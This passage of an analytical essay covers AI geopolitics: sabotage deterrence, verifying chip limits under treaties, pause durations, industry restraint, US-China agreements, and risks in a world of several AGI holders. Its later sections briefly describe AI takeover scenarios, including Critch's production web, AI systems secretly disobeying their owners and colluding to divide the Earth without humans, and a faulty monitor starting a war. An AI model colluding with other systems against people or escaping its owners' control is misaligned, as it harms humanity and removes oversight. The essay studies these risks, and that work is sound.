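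Sabotage would have to be very reliable to deter a determined government. If a government values winning at 20 times what its project costs, it should go ahead unless sabotage has at least a 95% chance of stopping the project. MIRI therefore expects that states would have to threaten broader punishment, which is more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even when it fails to stop the project. The target has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and if it still refuses to negotiate, its intentions become clear.

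Mazarr worries most about war by mistake. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with almost paranoid intensity. Hendrycks and Khoja say the race creates this danger, since governments would consider sabotage even if nobody had named it or written a theory about it. They are probably right that spies already make such plans. But a public doctrine of sabotage could still make an attack more likely, because armed forces would train for it and politicians would promise to carry it out.

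In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each of three steps in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance of a six-month delay. By his own definitions, though, the delay requires only the first two steps, so its chance is 42%. The 17-point difference covers cases in which China's attacks cause the delay but the United States refuses to back down, when war would be most likely.

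He also notes that people who want MAIM to work should oppose the strictest security at AI developers, so that rivals can see what is happening and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But spies who can watch a project may also be able to steal its models, which would bring more competitors into the race.

### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

Under Mazarr's proposed strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its power stations, computer networks and public services to withstand attacks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry harder to disrupt.

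The choice between these strategies and MAIM depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single advance would let one country rule the rest. If he is right, the problem is manageable and attacking data centres would be reckless. But under his strategy, only a promise would restrain the leader if progress is sudden.

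His strategy also does little to slow the race, because both countries would keep investing to stay level. And a government that buries or scatters its data centres to protect them may appear to be preparing to race without interruption. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against some kinds of protection for this reason.

### What a treaty would limit

A treaty could restrain both sides without attacks if each could verify that the other was complying. Most proposals would regulate any model whose training exceeds a set threshold of computing operations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a conditional treaty of this kind. For models above the threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could then order a pause if the risk was unacceptable.

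The tests that would trigger a pause are still unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A model that can't answer difficult questions about viruses probably can't help anyone make one, but a model that answers them well may still be of little use in a laboratory. What happens after an inconclusive test therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer can continue if the safety institutes must prove danger, but must stop if it has to prove safety, as Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil have proposed.

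Some stricter proposals would let only a joint international laboratory build models above a second, higher threshold. Another, by Tolga Bilge, would ban everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A ban based only on computing would still let developers improve their models through better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence that would restrict research as well as chips. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors might be able to monitor both the computers and the people. Monitoring the people would achieve much less once AI did most of the research.

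### What inspectors could check in 2026

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals and divides verification into three jobs for inspectors: monitoring the chips that countries declare, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding any chips that countries hide. The paper covers only what is technically possible, not whether governments would allow the inspections.

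Monitoring declared chips looks feasible. Inspectors could work inside the data centres, using cameras and instruments that measure electricity use and network traffic. If the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they could have the chips switched off. Tracking new chips is feasible too, because few companies make them.

More convenient methods, such as chips that measure their own use, are less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that many treaty proposals depend on technology that does "not yet exist at governance grade". Without such tools, inspectors could still enforce a complete shutdown, but it would be much harder to let a data centre serve hospitals while making sure it trained nothing dangerous. Governments are more likely to accept a treaty that prevents only dangerous training than one that requires a complete shutdown.

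Finding hidden chips is the hardest task. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI searched only for large sites, using public sources, so governments with spies could find more. Satellites can reliably detect a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government could fill a site of that size by hiding about one in every 2,000 of the world's AI chips.

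The table estimates how long such a site would take to reach various thresholds. It assumes each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's maximum. The first four thresholds come from proposals by Miotti and Wasil; Bilge; Robert Trager and colleagues; and the campaign group PauseAI. Scholefield and colleagues compare these proposals.

| Training operations | Who proposed or used the threshold | Time needed at a hidden 10-megawatt site |
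|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI, and the European Union's AI Act | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 executive order | 9½ months |
| 10²⁷ | Forethought's plan for a joint project | 8 years |

Satellites alone could therefore help enforce the highest threshold but not the lower ones, and the highest threshold would soon be too high. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 10²⁶ in two years. Treaty members would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would make hidden sites more useful. It is therefore important to start tracking new chips soon, before more of them end up in unidentified buildings.

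### How long a pause could last

A pause could also become harder to enforce as the number of chips grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their models but keep installing chips. If the country that is behind secretly resumes work, the leader has to notice and respond before that country catches up. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumed two years later, because it would have far more chips.

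The countries can respond by monitoring each other more closely, until the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts. Even so, they raise doubts about proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause for five years from 2035. A treaty that limited new chips as well as training would give the two countries longer, because growth in computing shortens the warning time.

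In the model, a follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American export controls might therefore make a pause easier to verify, even though China resents them.

### What made earlier agreements hold

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews five international security arrangements and concludes that inspection is essential. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors revealed the program. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors, who visit factories and watch countries destroy their stocks. Under START I, an arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, inspectors stayed at certain sites day and night and checked every vehicle large enough to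 carry items that the treaty limited.

Inspections have to show whether an agreement is being kept without exposing too many secrets. The United States rejected a plan for checking biological laboratories partly because it might have exposed companies' secrets. AI companies could raise the same objection more forcefully, because inspectors may need to know what a data centre's computers are working on, rather than just measure a lorry, as they can at a missile factory.

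Good inspections can't save an agreement if a government wants to leave it. In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors reported that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped complying. Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, blaming Western support for Ukraine. An AI treaty could collapse in the same way during a dispute over Taiwan.

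Someone also has to act when inspectors find a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency can only report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can veto any punishment. If those two countries signed an AI treaty, the real penalty for breaking it would be that the other side started work again.

Finally, agreements have to keep up with technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, requires unanimous consent for every decision. Other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. AI thresholds may need revision every few months, so unanimity would be a poor rule for setting them.

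### What middle powers could do together

Several countries without a leading AI developer control essential parts of the chip industry. The Netherlands has ASML, whose lithography machines print the most advanced chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Two of them, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could jointly refuse to supply anyone who rejected inspections.

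One supplier could seriously disrupt AI chip production by itself, because every stage is necessary. But members of a bloc would share the lost sales and could support one another if Washington or Beijing retaliated. A refusal by South Korea would take effect faster than one by the Netherlands, since factories need a constant supply of memory but can keep using the lithography machines they already own.

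Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, if all supplies of new chips stopped, developers would after a year have a quarter of the computing power they had expected. They would still have the chips they already owned, so the bloc could slow the race but not end it. Its members would also be taking a large risk, because ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American military protection.

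Countries such as Canada or Brazil could use access to their markets as leverage. If a group of middle powers barred sales of large models that had not been independently audited, developers would have to accept the audits or lose those customers. The European Union already has special rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This pressure costs less than a chip embargo, but it doesn't affect models that a company or an army uses only internally.

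### Restraint among companies

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it abandoned that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This makes some sense for a company that distrusts its rivals' safety work. But if every developer adopted the same policy, only a company well ahead of all the others would ever pause, and nobody would pause in a close race.

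In a hypothetical industry of five similar companies, a six-month pause would cost each company $10 billion in lost sales. Each company that pauses lowers the risk of a serious accident, which is worth $3 billion to each of the five companies. A company that pauses alone loses $7 billion. If all five pause, each gains $5 billion, but a company that keeps working while the other four pause gains $12 billion. Each company therefore prefers to let the others pause, which economists call free riding. The calculation also leaves out people outside the industry, who might benefit most from a pause but don't pay the companies for it.

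A contract could solve the problem if the companies were free to sign one. Competition law in the United States and Europe generally prevents rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, because such agreements usually raise prices. Good intentions may not be a defence, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. AI companies could argue that a pause protects the public in a way that ordinary price-fixing doesn't, but they would be taking a legal risk.

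Each company can still pause on its own. Companies could also ask lawmakers for an exemption, or for a rule that applies to all of them. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers pause together when tests find dangerous abilities in a model. If a regulator ordered the pause, the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It proposes that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the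 industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. Its provisions include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might discover that a company was cutting corners, and the embarrassment could lead it to stop. But the accord doesn't require any company to wait for a slower rival or spend longer on testing, and no Chinese developer signed it.

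On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who helped propose MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might be unable to control a superintelligence far more capable than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he urged AI researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

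### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have made the most progress on communication. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, would make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. An American analyst quoted in CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi* called this the first nuclear agreement of any kind between the two countries.

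On 25 September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked a hospital in the other, because officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) links to an 11 November report announcing the launch of the talks.

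Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. This would cover much more than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Trump and Xi did put something else in writing the same day, a joint declaration with Russia's President Putin that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

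The Chinese account is less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". That describes something Xi wanted and doesn't mention an agreed rule for armed forces. The two accounts are compatible, but China could later deny having promised what Bessent described.

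Even Bessent's version leaves the important terms undefined. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets is "involved" in the decision, though he may only be trusting the machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations unless governments specified which decisions people must make. Neither government has explained how the other would verify its compliance. In September, the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

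Trump's remarks on regulation seem to conflict. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. But Frudd (2026), in the Epoch Times report *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He also told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". He may mean that each country should write its own rules after talking to the other, without an international body above them. He has not said what the rules would require.

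None of these accounts mentions a limit on training, inspections of data centres or a plan to share AI's benefits. Bessent said the understanding on military decisions would not affect the competition between the two countries. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government tightened restrictions on Chinese access to American chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he thinks American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

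## A world in which several actors hold AGI

The American lead that Bessent wants to keep might only delay other countries' AGI. Suppose that several states or firms eventually build AGI, that each system obeys its holder, and that no holder can defeat all the others. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a speculative essay, contrasts such a world with one in which a single AGI controls everything. A world with several holders would have some protection against a global tyrant, but more people could start a disaster and nobody would be in charge of preventing one.

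### The case for several holders

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, argues that people worry too little about a single AGI project because it seems safer and more likely. Anyone seeking ultimate power would need to capture only one organisation, and the most ruthless candidate might succeed. If several actors held AGI, a tyrant who took over one would still face the rest, and his opponents would have somewhere to flee.

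The essay also claims that concentrated power has historically gone together with totalitarianism and genocide. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even the worst regimes had foreign rivals, and no government has ever ruled the whole world. Foreign rivals may also do little to protect people from their own government.

If several actors held AGI, each could keep its own values and its own religion or political system, whereas a single project could impose one on everyone forever. Some actors would keep cruel systems, and the others would have to persuade or threaten them to change.

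Mistakes would be easier to find and correct if several actors held AGI. If one world authority gave everyone a new AI-designed drug that caused dementia ten years later, the whole world would be affected. If there were eight holders and only three approved the drug, doctors could compare those three holders' patients with patients elsewhere. Many companies and users would also find more flaws in AI systems than a single organisation testing its own.

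Finally, a government has less reason to attack a rival's AGI project if it expects to have AGI itself. To reduce the risk of attack in this way, though, the leader would have to convince others that it would let them catch up. Some Americans would object that the United States has a brief chance to secure liberal values worldwide and would lose it once China caught up.

### Many chances for a disaster

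Suppose each holder of AGI has a 1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe through an accident, a malicious order or a war. If these chances are independent, the probability that t years pass without a catastrophe when there are n holders is 0.99 to the power of n × t. The 1% is invented, but risk would accumulate similarly for other small numbers.

| Holders | Chance of catastrophe within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
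|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 2 | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 10 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If each holder of AGI has the same constant yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, one holder is as dangerous over a century as ten are over a decade. Having only one holder would therefore just postpone the catastrophe unless that holder reduced its yearly risk, which might be easier without rivals to keep up with.

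Ten holders could also keep the chance of a catastrophe below 10% over a century, but each would have to cut its yearly risk from 1% to about 0.01%. If each holder's risk instead started at 1% and halved every year, the chance that any of the ten ever caused a catastrophe would be about 18%.

### Shared defences and shared flaws

Defences can reduce the danger even if some holders remain careless. Suppose the holders jointly monitor new diseases, stockpile vaccines and repair vulnerable software, and this stops nine out of ten would-be catastrophes. The ten-year risk of catastrophe with ten holders would fall from 63% to just under 10%, about the same as with one undefended holder.

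Some of the necessary software already exists. "Multipolar AI is Underrated" describes seL4, the core of an operating system, which gives each program access only to the memory and devices it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one program can't easily reach the others. Engineers have proved mathematically that this separation works, and vehicles protected by seL4 withstood an attack test run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Stopping an engineered virus would be harder, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

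The calculation also changes if the holders' systems tend to fail together. If all ten ran copies of the same model, for example, a hidden flaw might affect every copy in the same year. If the copies always failed together, the chance of at least one failure in ten years would be only 10%, the same as for one copy.

Correlated failures are dangerous if AGI holders rely on one another for protection. Suppose two holders can each contain the other's failures, so that a catastrophe happens only if both systems fail in the same year, and each system has a 1% chance of failing in any given year. If the failures are independent, the ten-year risk of catastrophe is about 0.1%. If they always happen together, it is about 10%.

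Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that AI agents with a common flaw can all confidently reach the same wrong conclusion. Their agreement looks like successful checking, so the mistake may be hard to notice. A general who asked three AI systems whether a missile warning was real might get the same wrong answer from all three. Buying the systems from different companies would help only if the companies hadn't trained them on the same data or copied one another's models.

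### Copyable workers and the price of labour

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the effects of competition in a world with many powers, cheap digital workers, little regulation and secure property rights. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, human wages would fall to about the cost of using a machine instead, the same ceiling as in Restrepo's model. That could be too little to live on, so people without capital would depend on charity or redistribution.

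Copying digital workers could push wages below what people need to live on. Suppose a digital accountant costs $1 an hour to run and earns $5. Its owner gains by running a second copy, and competitors do the same, until an hour of accounting costs little more than $1. A human accountant who needs $4 an hour for food and rent can't compete. The economist Tyler Cowen is more optimistic and expects machines to keep complementing people, with the rich employing others as coaches, companions and motivators.

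Digital workers, whether AI systems or brain emulations (detailed computer copies of human brains), might become poor if they had their own incomes and could reproduce. A population that doubled every month would grow about a millionfold in 20 months, far faster than any economy is likely to grow. If every new mind received resources from a common pool, the minds that copied themselves most would soon outnumber the others and use up the pool. Requiring whoever creates a mind to provide for it could prevent this.

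Bostrom also worries about how employers would treat such workers. *Superintelligence 18*, notes on the next part of the chapter, explains that an employer might copy an emulation for one task and delete it afterwards, in a sense killing a person. In the long run, the most competitive minds might have no conscious experiences, in which case there would be an advanced civilisation with nobody to enjoy it.

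The economist Robin Hanson, who has studied emulations in detail, finds this too gloomy. In a discussion of the notes, he argues that even poor emulations could live without hunger, pain or illness, and in what we would call luxury. He advises people to look at such lives from the inside before condemning them. The notes also express doubt that most humans would end up poor, since even modest investments would grow enormously if nobody stole them.

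Copying would be a problem for elections too, because a rich person could create a million voters who all agreed with him. One member of the reading group suggested giving each family of copies a fixed number of votes, however large it became. Another replied that enforcing such rules would require a monopoly of power, which would bring back the singleton.

Competition between AGI holders puts those who follow any such rule at a disadvantage. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One puts nearly everything into chips and robots and grows by 45% a year, while the other spends more on its people and grows by 30%. After 20 years, the generous country's output is 190 times what it was, so its people may live very well, but its rival's economy is nearly nine times as large. If military strength depends on output, the generous country will have to trust its rival to show restraint or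 spend less on its people.

### Harm without a culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines how companies could cause human extinction even if no single company was mainly responsible. His story begins with software that helps managers run their businesses. The software works so well that companies use it to replace managers, and later engineers and most other staff. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind.

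Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing then trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. In one version, countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. People depend on the companies too much to shut them down by the time they realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

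Critch tells several versions of the story to show that the outcome doesn't depend on the details. The production web forms whether companies automate managers or engineers first, and whether banks keep up with the automated companies or lose their business. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person soon rejoins them. Repairing or closing one company would therefore achieve little.

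The story doesn't fully fit a world in which AGI obeys its holders, because the companies' software pursues goals that nobody properly understands. If the companies obeyed their shareholders, the shareholders could order a halt before they ran out of air. But obedient companies could still do serious damage together. Suppose ten companies can each build a factory that earns its owners 3 and causes 10 in pollution damage, which the owners of all ten companies share equally. Each factory brings its own owners a net gain of 2, so every company builds one, and each group of owners ends up earning 3 and bearing 10 in damage.

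Owners can escape this trap if they agree on a limit and enforce it, as governments did when they phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Critch recommends both building AI systems that strongly resist pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure.

### When institutions no longer need people

People could lose control even without a physical disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can vote or boycott a company, but their ability to withhold work may protect them more.

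If AI does the work that governments now need citizens to do, citizens lose the protection that this dependence gives them, even if each AI system does exactly what its user asks. Governments funded by oil revenue already tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. A government funded by taxes from AI companies could become similar, and its automated police would fire on a crowd if ordered to.

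Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people live comfortably but have little influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but remain marginal in the countries around them. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

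Redistribution could prevent poverty but create another kind of dependence. Workers have some influence over the government because they pay taxes, but a government that paid everyone's income would have power over them. A country could try to keep people in charge of its companies and armed forces, but it might then fall behind countries that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps and to depend on international coordination. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment".

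In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes the pressures that worsen the decline but leaves out those that might slow it. People who see their influence shrinking may organise and fight back, and may even do so before AGI arrives, because they react to expectations as well as events. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it.

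This is a good reason not to regard the decline as inevitable. But in earlier conflicts people could strike or refuse to fight, and those threats would mean little once AI did most of the work. Resistance would have its best chance while employers and armies still needed people. It would also have to spread to several countries, because a country that changed course alone would be at a competitive disadvantage.

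### Why AGI holders might fight

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. In 1995, James Fearon explained why rational governments may still fail to reach one. He also doubts that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence.

Suppose countries A and B disagree over territory and resources worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 40 and 60.

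Private information can prevent a deal. If each country has a secret cyberweapon and thinks its own chance of winning is 65%, each expects to gain 55 by fighting, and no division of 100 can give both 55. They can't easily correct the mistake by talking, because each has reason to exaggerate its strength, and a country that proved it had the weapon would help the other side defend against it.

War can also happen when both sides know everything. Suppose A's AI is improving so fast that B's chance of winning a war will fall from 50% to 10% next year. They are competing over 100 units of value, 5 from this year and 95 from all later years, and each would lose 10 units by fighting. B can expect 40 by fighting now. If B waits, A could give it all 5 this year, but A would concede at most 19.5 afterwards, because A could then expect 75.5 from a war. B would get at most 24.5 by waiting, so it attacks.

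Both countries would have been better off if A had given B 45 in return for peace. But A would have no reason to give B that much once it became stronger, which is why political scientists call this a commitment problem. A smaller shift in power need not cause a war. If B expected its chance of winning to fall only to 30%, it might get as much as 43.5 by waiting, more than it could expect from fighting. AGI is dangerous in this respect because it could produce in months a shift that once took decades.

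### Whether AGI could make peace easier

AGI might help with the problem of private information. Two countries could let an AI inspector examine their forces, estimate who would win a war, and then erase everything else it had learned. They would first have to trust the inspector's design and the computer it ran on.

"Multipolar AI is Underrated" proposes AI representatives that look for deals, negotiate them and make promises easier to trust. It describes work by Critch and others on programs that can read each other's code. Suppose states A and B each put their border forces under the control of such a program. A's program holds fire if it can verify from B's code that B's program will too, and B's program works the same way. Neither state could then gain by secretly instructing its program to attack.

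People can't prove their intentions by showing their code, so this method could allow agreements that are impossible now. But A would have to prove that the code it showed was the code in use, that it had no hidden army elsewhere, and that it couldn't replace the program next year. The last condition is the hardest to meet for a country that is becoming stronger. Instead of promising compensation later, A could keep B strong by sharing each improvement as it came, though few governments would do this willingly.

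Better monitoring can also create new dangers. In a story Critch calls a "flash war", two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and threaten all-out retaliation for any attack. One system malfunctions, reports an attack that hasn't happened, and sets off a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but the faulty system misleads them and the result is the same. Keeping people in charge would therefore help only if they had independent evidence of whether an attack had happened.

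### Commitment races and collusion

A country that can make a binding promise can also make a binding threat. In the original dispute, A could program its AI to go to war unless it received 58. B would then do better to accept 42 than to fight for 40. But B could make the same commitment, so each country would have a reason to commit first. Writers on this subject call this a commitment race. The table gives A's result first.

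| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 42, 58 |
| A commits | 58, 42 | 40, 40 |

If both countries commit to a threat without seeing whether the other has, neither can back down and war follows. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits with probability 80%, so war breaks out 64% of the time. The countries could avoid this by agreeing in advance to ignore any threat made before negotiations began, or by programming their AI to cancel a threat if it finds that the other side has made one too.

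AI systems that could easily make agreements with one another might also make them against people. Systems that secretly disobeyed their owners might prefer to cooperate with one another, whereas the case for several holders of AGI assumes that their systems would act as rivals. In the fastest version of Critch's production web scenario, three automated organisations avoid a conflict by agreeing to divide the Earth among themselves, and humans have no part in the deal.

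A reader commenting on "Multipolar AI is Underrated" suggests that several AGIs might still be safer than one. Even if people couldn't defeat a hostile AGI alone, their support might let a trustworthy AGI defeat it. If three AGIs with unrelated designs each have a 70% chance of being trustworthy, there is a 97% chance that at least one is, but also a 66% chance that at least one isn't. Three copies of the same design would probably be all trustworthy or all hostile, which would remove the advantage of having several.

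### What the holders would have to arrange

A stable world with several holders would need limits on the most dangerous uses of AGI, such as designing pandemic viruses or launching nuclear weapons automatically, and every holder would have to observe them. If nine of ten holders each cut their yearly risk of catastrophe to 0.01% but the tenth stayed at 1%, the combined ten-year risk would still be about 10%, nearly all of it from the tenth. The holders would also need some limits on economic competition, because the production web and gradual disempowerment could develop without anyone using a forbidden weapon.

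Because limits would sometimes fail, the holders would need shared defences, some of which should be open to countries without AGI. An epidemic that began in Malawi would soon reach the holders, so giving Malawi disease monitoring and vaccines would protect everyone.

The holders would need a way to settle disputes before either side's AI acted on a threat. After a cyberattack, a joint panel could establish whose system had caused it and how much its owner should pay. The panel would also have to deal with resources nobody owns yet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought, lists the division of newly valuable resources in space among the problems that would remain even if people kept control of AI. Bostrom cites work by Hanson predicting that, without a singleton, a race to colonise space would waste much of what it reached.

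Finally, each party that could start a war would have to prefer its share to fighting. In the example where war costs each side 10, a country with a 20% chance of winning expects 10 from a war, so it would reject a share worth less than 10. If its strength later changed, the division might have to change too.

A country with a 5% chance of winning a war would expect fighting to leave it worse off, so its rivals could offer it nothing and still have peace. Most countries without AGI would probably be in this position. An arrangement can therefore prevent war among AGI holders without giving the rest of the world any of the benefits.

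### Whether this would be a singleton by agreement

If the holders could enforce their whole agreement, they would arguably have created a singleton, since Bostrom's definition doesn't require a world government. Ten holders that always united against a violator would have a single authority above them. Their agreement would also settle territorial disputes, as a singleton would.

An agreement among AGI holders might not create a singleton, which must be able to stop any threat to its supremacy. Holders that kept their own armies and AGI might be able to leave, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement might also cover only a few subjects, such as viruses and nuclear launches, and leave each holder to decide its own taxes, religion and laws. Humanity would then cooperate on those subjects without acting as a single agent in general.

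The second answer better describes any agreement that governments are likely to sign soon. But an agreement that holders could leave might not keep the risk low for long. An agreement that held ten powers to a yearly risk of 0.01% each for a century would probably have to prevent them from leaving, which would make it close to a singleton, at least on safety. If its leaders became corrupt, no independent power would be left to oppose them.

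A narrow singleton could enforce a few rules and deliberately preserve different societies within it, as Bostrom suggests a good singleton might. Keeping it narrow would be difficult, because inspectors who could find a secret virus laboratory anywhere in the world could probably also find a dissident. The holders might divide the inspectors' powers among several bodies and require broad agreement before using force, but each added veto would make it harder to stop a real attack.

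A catastrophe could make governments more willing to accept such an authority. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. But the first AGI catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. A country that expects to become weaker has good reason to insist on starting early, because it can still demand inspections, a veto or its own copy of the system while its rivals need its consent.
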